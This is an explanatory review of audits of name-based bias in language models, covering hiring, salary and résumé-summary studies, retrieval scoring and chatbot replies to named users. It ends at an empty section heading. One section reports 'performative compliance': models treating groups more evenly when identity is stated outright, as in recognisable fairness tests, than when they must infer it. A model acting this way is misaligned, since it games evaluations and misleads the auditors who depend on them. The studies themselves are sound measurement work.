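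Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the models' apparent bias against white people is a reaction to unusual wording, since writers rarely mention that someone is white. In support, they found similar patterns for men and heterosexual people, whose gender and sexuality also usually go unmentioned. However, many models also classified sentences about African Americans as negative more often than average. Unusual wording can't explain that result, because writers commonly mention that someone is Black. Some templates may also affect the results for another reason. One praises "a splendid show" of a group's heritage, and the phrase "White heritage" may have a negative association because racist writers use it. Testing the wording explanation directly would require training a model on text that mentions every group's race equally often, which the researchers considered too expensive.

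Using names avoids the unusual label, since "Emily is a cartoonist" is an ordinary sentence. Kohankhaki and colleagues did not test names, but they point out that the pattern is absent from studies that identify groups without adding labels to the text. A rare name may still be unfamiliar to the model, and any name may be unexpected in a document that normally has none.

One remedy is to include a version without the label, such as "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO" and "a Black CEO". This version isn't perfectly neutral, because a model may assume that an unspecified CEO is white. Tests of names can similarly include a version without a name. In Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, including a surname lowered Qwen 3.7 Max's scores for candidates by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Someone who compared only the elite surnames with no surname might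 have reported a bias against the elite.

### Any new word can change a score

A model might react to a name swap simply because a word has changed. The search system in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* shows how this can happen. Given a query such as "Who is an experienced doctor?", it scores a professional profile by finding the best match in the profile for each token of the query:

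S = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector for token i of the query, dⱼ is the vector for token j of the profile, and their product measures how similar they are. Each token's vector depends on the words around it, so changing a name can alter how well the rest of the profile matches the query. In one example, the same profile scored 2.47 with the name Neha and 2.72 with the name Jasmine.

The study compared name swaps with other replacements:

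| Replacement | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Emily by an invented word, such as Zephyrox | 13.7% |
| One name by another, such as Emily by Lakisha | 11.4% |
| One institution by another, such as Harvard by Stanford | 4.7% |
| "Dedicated" by "committed" | 3.4% |
| "Ten" by another number | 1.5% |

Swapping names changes the score more than seven times as much as swapping numbers. But using an invented word such as Zephyrox has at least as large an effect as swapping names, even though the word belongs to no ethnic group. A large change in the score is therefore not evidence that the system reacts to ethnicity. The comparison is imprecise because it uses only five pairs of words for each kind of replacement. Invented words are also an imperfect control, because they remove a recognisable name and usually consist of more tokens.

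The paper's main measure was instead a ratio of how much the matches changed for grammatical words, such as "who" and "is", to how much they changed for words such as "experienced" and "doctor". An earlier draft had treated a high ratio as a sign that the system responded to identity. The ratio was 1.39 after a name swap, but it was 1.59 for invented words and up to 1.61 for numbers. The finding that names had no demonstrably larger effect than other replacements concerns this ratio, not the total change in the score.

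Spelling is another possible cause. The study tried to predict each name's effect on the matches for grammatical words from the effects of the other 59 names. The letter sequences in a name explained 12.8% of the variation, and the race and gender associated with it together explained 10.9%. Names from the same group often have similar spellings, so it is unclear from these figures whether the system responds to the spelling or to the group.

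The within-group name swaps described earlier are a better control than invented words, because both versions contain a real name.

### An association is not a decision

Asking a model what a name suggests is quicker than testing its decisions, but a strong association need not affect a decision, as Gemini's answers about Chilean surnames showed. Abdullah X added ten rare surnames with no particular status to check whether models associated elite surnames with status only because they were unusual. All eight models gave the elite surnames a higher probability of high status than the rare ones, so rarity alone does not explain the association.

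In five models, the difference between scores for elite and common surnames across 192 fictional profiles was reliably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. The results for two others were too imprecise to tell. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest standardised effect, 0.095 in favour of elite surnames, but the second-weakest association.

Across the models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship is still possible. Abdullah X also cites a larger comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others, which covered hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held across settings.

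The wording of the association test also matters, because it required the models to guess. When Abdullah X let them answer that a surname did not give enough information, four models always gave that answer. One of them was GPT-5.4 Mini, which had put 41 more points on high status for elite surnames when it had to choose.

The profiles contained evidence on four relevant criteria, so a surname could add little. An employer who gives a model less information may get a different result. The remedy is to test the decision itself, with as much evidence as the model would have in use. Abdullah X had also planned to repeat the runs and try English prompts, but cancelled these checks because spending had passed a preset limit of $6.75.

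### Tests that are easy to recognise

Post-training often teaches models to avoid treating groups differently. A model may do this more reliably when a prompt states someone's race and gender, as many fairness tests do, than when it must infer them. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) call this "performative compliance" in *Moral Safety in LLMs*.

They gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two options. People had marked which option was better for a person described in the dilemma. A model first chose without knowing who this person was. It then chose again after learning the person's gender and ethnic or religious group, either from a label such as "woman, Hispanic" or by solving a logic puzzle with clues such as "Exactly 2 people are Asian." The researchers calculated:

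net effect = share of choices that switched in the person's favour − share that switched against the person

Each share counts only the cases in which such a switch was possible. One model rarely gave a usable answer, so the main results cover the other 13. When puzzles replaced labels, switches against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points and switches in the person's favour rose by 0.9 points. The models solved over 90% of the puzzles, and nearly all the failures were unreadable answers, so confusion about the person's identity does not explain the result.

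However, the net effect compares decisions before and after the model learns who someone is, rather than one group with another. When puzzles replaced labels, it fell from +2.8 to −0.9 points for women and from +0.5 to −2.7 for men. Women's advantage over men therefore hardly changed, from 2.3 points to 1.8. But white people's advantage over Hispanic people grew from 2.9 points to 5.0.

Much of the shift thus affected everyone, perhaps because solving a puzzle first changes how a model chooses. Shafiei and colleagues tested this by adding a puzzle with no demographic content. They concluded that the extra reasoning accounts for most of the effect in smaller models, while hiding the label matters more in the most advanced ones.

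A further version used names instead of labels or puzzles. The net effect was lower than with labels in 8 of the 13 models and higher in 5. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 58% of the time. But the changes were often large. Gemini 3 Flash went from +11.4 with labels to −17.5 with names, while Gemma 2 9B went from −1.7 to +9.2. A test with explicit labels can therefore predict poorly how a model responds to names, but it doesn't consistently make models look fairer than they are. Researchers should test both labels and names on the same cases, and compare the groups separately for each.

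### Other languages and scripts

Most of the tests described so far use English and names in Latin letters. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, tested whether the results carry over to Chinese and Thai. They combined 100 first names with 50 last names for each of nine ethnic groups, which gave 45,000 full names. Given only a full name, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict the person's score in a mathematics competition and rate the person's authenticity.

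The English prompts used Latin letters. The Chinese and Thai prompts used either Latin letters or the script of the prompt for all the names, including those of Black and white Americans. The researchers ranked the groups under each condition and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a group's two ranks, and n is the number of groups. If one group falls from first to sixth and the five behind it each move up one place, Σd² is 25 + 5 = 30. With nine groups, ρ is 0.75.

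When names were in Latin letters, GPT-4o-mini's mathematics rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 across prompt languages. The average correlation between its rankings with Latin letters and those with Chinese or Thai script was only 0.66. With Thai prompts, it ranked Chinese names first in Latin letters but sixth in Thai script. DeepSeek-V3's mathematics rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.90, and it always put Chinese names first and Black names last.

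Ratings of authenticity were less stable in both models. GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names last in English but first when both the prompt and the names were in Thai. The cause is unclear, because changing the script also changes the tokens, and each script may have appeared in different kinds of training text.

Rankings also don't show how large the differences are, so groups with almost equal scores can change places by chance. The researchers took some of the names from the rosters of international academic and music competitions, whose participants often come from wealthier families. The models were given only names, so the differences in ranking might have little effect on decisions when a model also sees candidates' test results. Still, the findings are reason enough not to rely on an English audit for a system that reads applications in Thai.

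### A checklist of controls

| Possible error | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The names also differ in class, age or nationality | Have people rate the names, and match the name pools on these traits | The gap shrinks when the pools match |
| The model does not connect the names with the groups | Ask it to guess the group in a separate conversation | It makes the same guess for nearly every name |
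| The result holds only for one kind of cue | Repeat the test with another cue that occurs in real use | The gap changes direction |
| A label or name makes the text unusual | Add a version without it | Every group differs from this version in the same direction |
| Any new word changes the score | Swap names within groups, and try invented names and unrelated words | These swaps change the score as much as swaps between groups |
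| An association does not affect decisions | Test the decision with realistic evidence | The association is strong but the decisions are the same |
| The model recognises a fairness test | Use labels and names on the same cases | The gap between groups depends on which is used |
| The result does not carry over to another language or script | Test every combination in which the system will operate | The groups change places |

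## Do names change what models decide about people?

Researchers have tested hiring more often than any other decision, and in many models a name does change the outcome. The effects are usually a few percentage points or less, and they don't all favour the same people. Some models invite Black and female applicants to interview more often than white and male applicants with identical résumés, while others estimate higher salaries for men.

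### Early audits

In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas and colleagues at Stanford asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car. According to Keita and colleagues, the models gave less favourable advice for names associated with minorities and women. Names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice. The gap could disappear when the prompt included a relevant number, such as an estimate of the car's value, perhaps because the number gave the model a better basis for its advice than the name.

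In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had found a different pattern of who benefits. They had a model write short scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a job or approve a loan. The prompt either stated the person's race and gender or suggested them through a name and pronouns. Without instructions against discrimination, Anthropic's Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people, and to disadvantage older people.

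Tamkin and colleagues compared groups by the log odds of a "yes". If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities for two groups, the difference is:

ln[P₁ / (1 − P₁)] − ln[P₂ / (1 − P₂)]

The log-odds scale reveals preferences that are hard to see in acceptance rates when a model accepts nearly everyone. If a model accepts 98% of one group and 97% of another, the difference in log odds is about 0.4, roughly the same as if it accepted 55% and 45%. A preference of the same strength can therefore produce a gap of 1 percentage point or 10, depending on the model's overall acceptance rate.

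### Interview decisions with more context

The scenarios became a standard starting point for later work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) combined them with an earlier study's method of changing the names on real résumés, in this case from information technology. Every prompt asked the model to screen a candidate and included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With these simple prompts, the four downloadable models they tested had racial gaps under 2 percentage points.

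Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest difference in interview rates across all the tests was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

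The effect of each detail depended on the rest of the prompt. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, Meta's details no longer produced a measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under this rule, so the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

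Models can respond to signs of race even when a résumé has no name. In one test, researchers used anonymous résumés that listed membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Deleting names would therefore not necessarily remove the preference, although it may not be only about race, because a college also suggests a region and a level of prestige.

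Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company description mattered because of the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted that language. The added details may instead have changed how many candidates the models accepted, which can widen a gap even if the preference stays the same. Comparing the gaps in log odds would help to show whether the preference itself changed.

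All the prompts contained an instruction against discrimination, so the results don't show whether the models would favour the same groups without it. The prompts also typically lacked a detailed job description, which an employer would normally supply. The experiment is still good evidence that a small gap in a bare prompt doesn't guarantee a small gap in actual use.

### Fourteen models from three years

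*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest comparison of models. The researchers took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The names came from the field experiments by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues. Each model judged one applicant at a time, at temperature zero, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

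OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. In all other pairs, it treated both alike. The signed gap is therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

This is almost exactly the disadvantage that Kline and colleagues measured among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and the other four had no detectable gap. Seven of the nine gaps remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

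The signed gaps understate how often the name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points, but its decision differed between the two applicants in 15.2% of pairs. For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 0.7 points and 2.3%. Gao and colleagues' confidence intervals ignore differences between individual names, so they are too narrow to support conclusions about Black and white names in general. An odd choice of names is still unlikely to explain why the direction of the gap differs between models, because the names for every model came from the same lists.

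### Salary estimates

An applicant who gets the job may still receive a lower offer. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral each estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

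Part of this gap comes from the descriptive words that the researchers varied along with the name. To measure each influence separately, they took 300 résumés and combined each gender's header (the name, title and pronouns) with each gender's wording. Four models estimated a salary for each combination. The table shows how much the male header or the male wording raised the estimates, as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

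| Model | Male header, recruiter | Male wording, recruiter | Male header, senior expert | Male wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (−0.41) | 1.03 | (−0.19) | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | (0.45) | 1.51 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | (0.47) | 2.85 |

The wording of the descriptions mattered in all eight cases, but the header had a clear effect in only four. So GPT-4o-mini's pay gap may come entirely from the descriptions. Paying more for a "business leader" than for a "people manager" isn't bias about names, and some employers would consider it reasonable.

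Keita and colleagues also told the models to base the salary on the name alone, although the prompt still contained the whole résumé. This widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations, including from 2.1% to 4.3% for Mistral as a recruiter. Because the instruction encourages the models to use the name, these figures show how much a name can influence them, but not how much it would in ordinary use.

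The differences between racial groups varied far more from model to model. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. The order of the groups is hard to interpret because, in a separate check, models identified the white versions as white in only 8% of cases and usually answered that they could not tell.

The models also wrote short recommendations. These used more words about warmth for the female versions and more words about assertiveness for most of the male ones, largely because the models repeated the descriptions in the résumé. When the wording was held constant, the header had a significant effect in only one of 16 comparisons, where the male header led to fewer words about assertiveness. So a name can affect the salary a model suggests without noticeably affecting how the model describes the person.

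### Opposite gaps in different occupations

Keita and colleagues found a pay gap in the same direction throughout, but an average can also hide large differences between jobs. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, examined 98 occupations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, and then studied how models assessed applicants. The average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

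In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, puts the gender difference in scores at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. Many applicants are close to the cutoff, so even a small difference can affect who passes. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than if she had been a man. Carrasco Farré therefore recommends auditing each occupation separately.

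Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, also found that the effect of gender depended on the occupation. They created more than 14,000 CVs representing the Mexican labour market in six occupational categories, and varied only the name and the stated gender. Neither study fully isolates the effect of the name. In the experiments on 98 occupations, stating someone's gender sometimes produced different patterns from suggesting it through a name.

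Removing the name from a résumé does not always hide the applicant's gender. In the same experiments, the researchers deleted direct references to gender from the résumés that the models had written, and a classifier still identified the intended gender with 81% accuracy. Together with Keita and colleagues' results on wording, this suggests that bias can enter before the employer sees the résumé. A woman who asks a chatbot to write her résumé may get a different description of her career than a man with the same career would, and the employer's model may then suggest a lower salary because of that description, even if her name is hidden.

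### Summaries written for a recruiter

Models also prepare material that other people use to make decisions. *Bias in the Tails* examined nearly a million summaries that four models wrote of 1,073 fictional résumés, each matched with real job advertisements. Only the applicant's name differed between versions of a résumé. The first three sentences of a summary had to report experience from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job. The summaries were not supposed to reveal the applicant's gender, and almost none contained the first name.

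The three factual sentences hardly depended on the name. The fourth was less stable, especially in the three downloadable models, where changing the name caused an unusually large shift in tone more often than repeating the prompt did. In one pair of summaries for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had the "ability to direct staff", and that the same applicant with a Black man's name had experience in "staff management". A classifier that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking the initiative scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90. Most readers would probably see less of a difference, so the classifier may exaggerate the effect.

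The researchers therefore checked whether the changes affected a decision. Two models rated each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, based on the résumé, the last sentence of a summary by Gemma, or the whole summary. Each applicant appeared under eight names. If k of the eight versions scored at least 6, the share of pairs of names with different outcomes is:

k(8 − k) / 28

If six versions pass and two fail, for example, the outcomes differ in 12 of the 28 pairs, or 43%. The averages were:

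| Model giving the rating | Résumé | Last sentence only | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

When the models rated the résumés directly, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini received only the last sentence, the researchers detected no difference between groups, but more individual outcomes changed with the name. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed these changes.

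But few employers would read only the last sentence. GPT-4o-mini's decisions depended on the name slightly less with the whole summary than with the résumé, while Gemma's depended on it slightly more. The rates also include random variation between runs. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a name swap caused a large change in the fourth sentence, repeating the prompt with the same name also caused one. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%. Name swaps mostly changed evaluations that were already unstable, so an employer could find many of the risky cases by running each résumé twice.

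### Why studies disagree about who benefits

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B favoured opposite groups when given the same applicants, jobs and prompt.

The bias can also depend on the kind of answer requested. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.1 points when Gao and colleagues asked whether to interview them. A closely related DeepSeek model estimated salaries 1.5% higher for the male header when Keita and colleagues had it act as a recruiter. The prompts and model versions differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they don't contradict each other. A model can recommend women for interview more often and still estimate lower salaries for them, which it may have learned to do from its training text.

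Test results can differ depending on whether the model chooses between two candidates or rates them separately. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) used pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, models favoured women's names in such choices but came close to parity when they rated each candidate alone.

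A forced choice can reveal a preference too weak to change a rating. Suppose a woman's name adds 0.3 to a model's score for choosing a candidate, and appearing first adds 0.5. At a temperature of one, the model chooses the woman with probability 0.69 if she comes first and 0.45 if she comes second, or 57% of the time over both orders. If the model instead rated the candidates on a scale from 1 to 10, both might receive an 8. Researchers have to vary the order, as Bhetwal and colleagues did in their test, because a researcher who always listed the woman second would report a preference for men.

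Bias can also depend on the combination of race and gender. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large experiment in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Comparing Black and white applicants without separating men from women could hide the disadvantage to Black men. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also reports that some systems that search résumés for the best matches to a job discriminate, especially against Black men.

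Models' decisions also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study of hiring emails in which models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but acceptance rates varied across the 820 prompt templates.

### Has post-training overcorrected?

Many newer studies find an advantage for women and minorities, the opposite of what researchers expected from models trained on human writing. A popular explanation is that models learn from their training text to favour white and male applicants, and developers then overcorrect for this in post-training.

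Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white applicants for teaching posts. They suggested this cause but said the true one was unclear. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, call a similar result in résumé scores "overdebiasing". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hire Me or Not?*, also suggest that efforts to align models may introduce new biases that run against traditional stereotypes.

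The change in the direction of bias that Gao and colleagues found between 2023 and 2024 fits the explanation. They add that the most recent OpenAI model in their study, GPT-5.4-mini, had no detectable gap for race or gender, which might mean that developers have learned to correct more precisely. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in this comparison from before the change. Claude 2, also from 2023, already tended to favour women and non-white people in Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of hiring that detected no racial or gender bias. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to how it treats names.

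If a single correction were responsible, one might expect models that strongly favour women to strongly favour Black applicants too. Gao and colleagues report that the gender and racial gaps are correlated across models. But Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women the most, had no detectable racial gap, and neither did Llama-3.3-70B, which also favoured women.

A general shift towards women would not by itself explain why models estimate higher salaries for men, or why women do worse in occupations dominated by men. Post-training may have targeted only decisions that look like discrimination tests, such as whether to interview Lakisha Washington. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any mixture of results would then fit it.

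The change in direction could have causes other than post-training. Newer models learned from different text, which may contain more discussion of discrimination. They may also associate the names with research on bias. Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal have appeared in many articles about bias since 2004, and a model that has learned what those articles conclude might favour Lakisha without any correction in post-training. Using less famous names would test this possibility.

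The best test of overcorrection would be to give the same résumés to one model before and after post-training, and ideally at several points in between. If the early version favoured white names and the final one favoured Black names, post-training would be the cause. The studies above compare finished models, which differ in training text, size and architecture as well as post-training. For now, overcorrection is a reasonable hypothesis about interview decisions, but it is unconvincing as an explanation for salaries.

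### Real applicants

As the car insurance example showed, a system can pass a swap test and still disadvantage a group through other facts about its members. Researchers need data on an employer's actual applicants to find out whether its system does this.

A Stanford-led study from 2026 examined real applications assessed through pymetrics, a hiring platform that has candidates play short computer games. As General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, reports, Asian applicants had the largest shortfall in recommendations. For a group g, the shortfall adds up the following over all positions j:

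shortfall = Σⱼ (number of applications from g) × (highest selection rate of any group − selection rate of g)

For Asian applicants, the total was about 29,000 applications. Earlier audits had combined the results for different positions and had not detected significant racial disparities. A small example shows how this can happen:

| | White applicants advanced | Asian applicants advanced |
|---|---|---|
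| Position 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Position 2 | 90 of 300 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) |

Asian applicants do worse in both positions, with a shortfall of 300 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.1 = 40 applications. Yet they do better overall, because more of them applied for the position that is easier to get. In the study of 98 occupations, by contrast, gaps in opposite directions offset each other in the average.

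The 29,000 figure is not a count of people rejected because of their race. Selection rates vary by chance, especially for positions with few applicants, and comparing each group with the highest rate counts some of this variation as a shortfall. The groups may also have performed differently in the games for reasons the data don't show. Swapping applicants' names would show whether names affect the scores, but it would probably find no effect here if the software scores only how people play.

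Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* points to another danger that tests of single decisions cannot measure, which is that every employer may reject the same person. If four employers each reject half of their applicants independently, someone who applies to all four has about a 6% chance of being rejected by all of them. If the employers all use the same score and cutoff, that chance rises to 50%, even though each still rejects half of its applicants.

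Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. A name test of Workday's software could show whether names affect its recommendations. Finding out how many of the applicants lost a job as a result would require their applications, the software's recommendations and the employers' final decisions.

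## Do chatbots answer users differently according to their names?

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, reports that people use ChatGPT more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. When someone writes their own résumé, the name in the conversation is theirs, and they haven't asked for a judgement on anyone. "First-person fairness" means fairness towards this user. In the models tested, the user's name seldom led to a harmful stereotype, but such stereotypes were far more common in some tasks than in others.

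### How a chatbot comes to know a name

Users often give their names incidentally, for example by pasting in a résumé or an email with a signature. The name then stays in the text the model processes, even if the conversation moves on to another topic.

A chatbot can also get a user's name from outside the current conversation. ChatGPT's custom instructions let users write a profile of themselves, and its memory feature saves facts from earlier chats. At the time of the study, memory was on by default, the user's name was the single most common memory, and ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of chats. Some other chatbots, such as Pi, required users to give a name.

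In one message from a public collection of chats, a user asks for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the saved name was Anthony, but only about half the time when it was Ashley. An engineering student called Ashley who got ideas for a nursery class could easily correct the misunderstanding, but she would have no reason to suspect from a single reply that her name had influenced it.

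### Replaying real conversations

Eloundou and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the user's name by taking the first message from real ChatGPT conversations and having models answer it again with different saved names. The names were typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. Results with the name stored in memory were highly correlated with results with the name stored in custom instructions.

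Software removed personal information from the private messages, and GPT-4o read them and returned statistics, because having people read them all would have been slow and intrusive. GPT-4o sorted messages into 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as employment, entertainment and travel. These tasks covered about a third of all messages. The people who checked GPT-4o's work saw only messages from two public collections.

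GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It received a message with two replies, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, and decided whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. The researchers didn't tell it which reply was written for which name. When they did in an earlier version, it called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the group labels. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the first reply.

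Two random replies can match a stereotype by chance, so the researchers subtracted the pairs that match it in reverse:

score = share of pairs that match a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that match its reverse

Let a be the probability that a woman's name gets the education projects, and b the probability that a man's name does. If the judge considers education for her and engineering for him harmful, the score for this message is:

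a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

For Ashley and Anthony, a is about 0.5 and b is 0.05, so the score is about 0.45. If both names got education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would match the stereotype and a quarter would reverse it, so the score would be zero. The score is a signed gap that counts only differences the judge considers harmful.

### Did people agree with the judge?

To check the verdicts on gender, the researchers had a diverse group of paid online workers rate 50 pairs of replies. They ran similar checks for race, with equal numbers of raters from the two groups in each comparison. The table shows how strongly GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average human rating, and how often the two agreed on the direction of the stereotype:

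| Groups compared | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The scores are fairly trustworthy for gender, where male and female raters gave similar answers, but not for Hispanic names. As judges, Llama and Claude models did no better than GPT-4o on gender, but the largest Llama model reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names, so a different judge might have improved that comparison.

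### Small averages, larger effects in some tasks

In GPT-4o-mini, which was widely used at the time, harmful gender stereotypes averaged a fraction of 1% in every domain. Rates were highest for open-ended writing, especially stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, had the highest rate, around 2% for stories on the study's chart. These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier.

A story leaves most decisions to the model, which has to invent a main character, an occupation and a plot. A request to fix a program leaves much less room for a stereotype. If w is a task's share of all conversations and h its score, the overall score is:

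overall score = Σ w × h, added up over all tasks

Suppose stories make up 2% of conversations and have a score of 1%, while everything else has a score of 0.02%. The overall score is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.02%, or about 0.04%. In a million conversations, stories would produce an excess of 200 harmful pairs, and all other tasks combined would produce an excess of 196. Someone who saw only the overall score would conclude that there was almost no problem, and would miss that stories account for about half of it.

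An average can also hide variation within a task. A score of 1% could mean a slight bias in every reply, or a score of 0.45, like Ashley's, on one message in 45 and zero on the rest. The second case is worse for the people who send those messages, but easier to fix once someone has identified the messages.

The domain averages also give every task in a domain the same weight, however often people request it, so they describe a typical task better than a typical conversation.

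### Differences that are not harmful stereotypes

The researchers also tested whether names affected the quality of replies. They used GPT-4o to rate GPT-4o-mini's replies to 100,000 real messages on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone, and detected no significant difference by gender or race.

The researchers then searched for differences they had not thought of in advance. GPT-4o read small batches of paired replies, suggested patterns, merged duplicates and checked every pair for each remaining pattern. The researchers kept only the patterns that a statistical test showed were unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o picked the reply to a woman's name as the one with simpler explanations 53% of the time and as the one with more technical terminology 47% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Stories written for users with women's names had female main characters more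 often.

A simpler explanation can be just as accurate and clear, so answers with these differences may still be equally good. The differences would still matter if women who ask about engineering regularly got less technical answers. But human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about features such as simple language, so the evidence for these differences is much weaker than the evidence on harmful stereotypes.

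### The effect of post-training

Eloundou and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning in post-training greatly reduced harmful stereotypes. Some suspect that post-training has overcorrected hiring decisions. If it had also overcorrected chat replies, they would often have run against the stereotype and received negative scores. The researchers rarely saw this, so in ordinary conversations the training seems to have reduced the bias without reversing it. This doesn't show whether post-training overcorrected hiring decisions, where the model has to accept or reject someone.

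### Later tests of newer models

OpenAI has since turned the method into a standard test for new models. The user writes "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model greets them, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o again judges the replies. The test has over 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o-mini's answers to them were especially biased. OpenAI estimates that they are about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten.

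In its safety report on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) gives scores of 0.006 for o3, 0.007 for o4-mini and 0.004 for o1, and describes the three as about equal. These scores had been divided by ten. The original scores were about 0.06, 0.07 and 0.04, so the name still had a noticeable effect on requests that invite stereotypes.

The division by ten is questionable for any model other than GPT-4o-mini. A newer model may show different stereotypes in response to other requests, and a test built from GPT-4o-mini's worst cases would miss them. Its score on these 600 requests could then fall while its bias in ordinary use stayed the same. OpenAI used the same kind of test for the GPT-5.6 models and reported the results in a chart, with no numbers in the text. Keeping the requests and the judge fixed makes it easier to compare generations of models, but a fresh sample of real messages would better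 show how current models treat their users.

### What a replay leaves out

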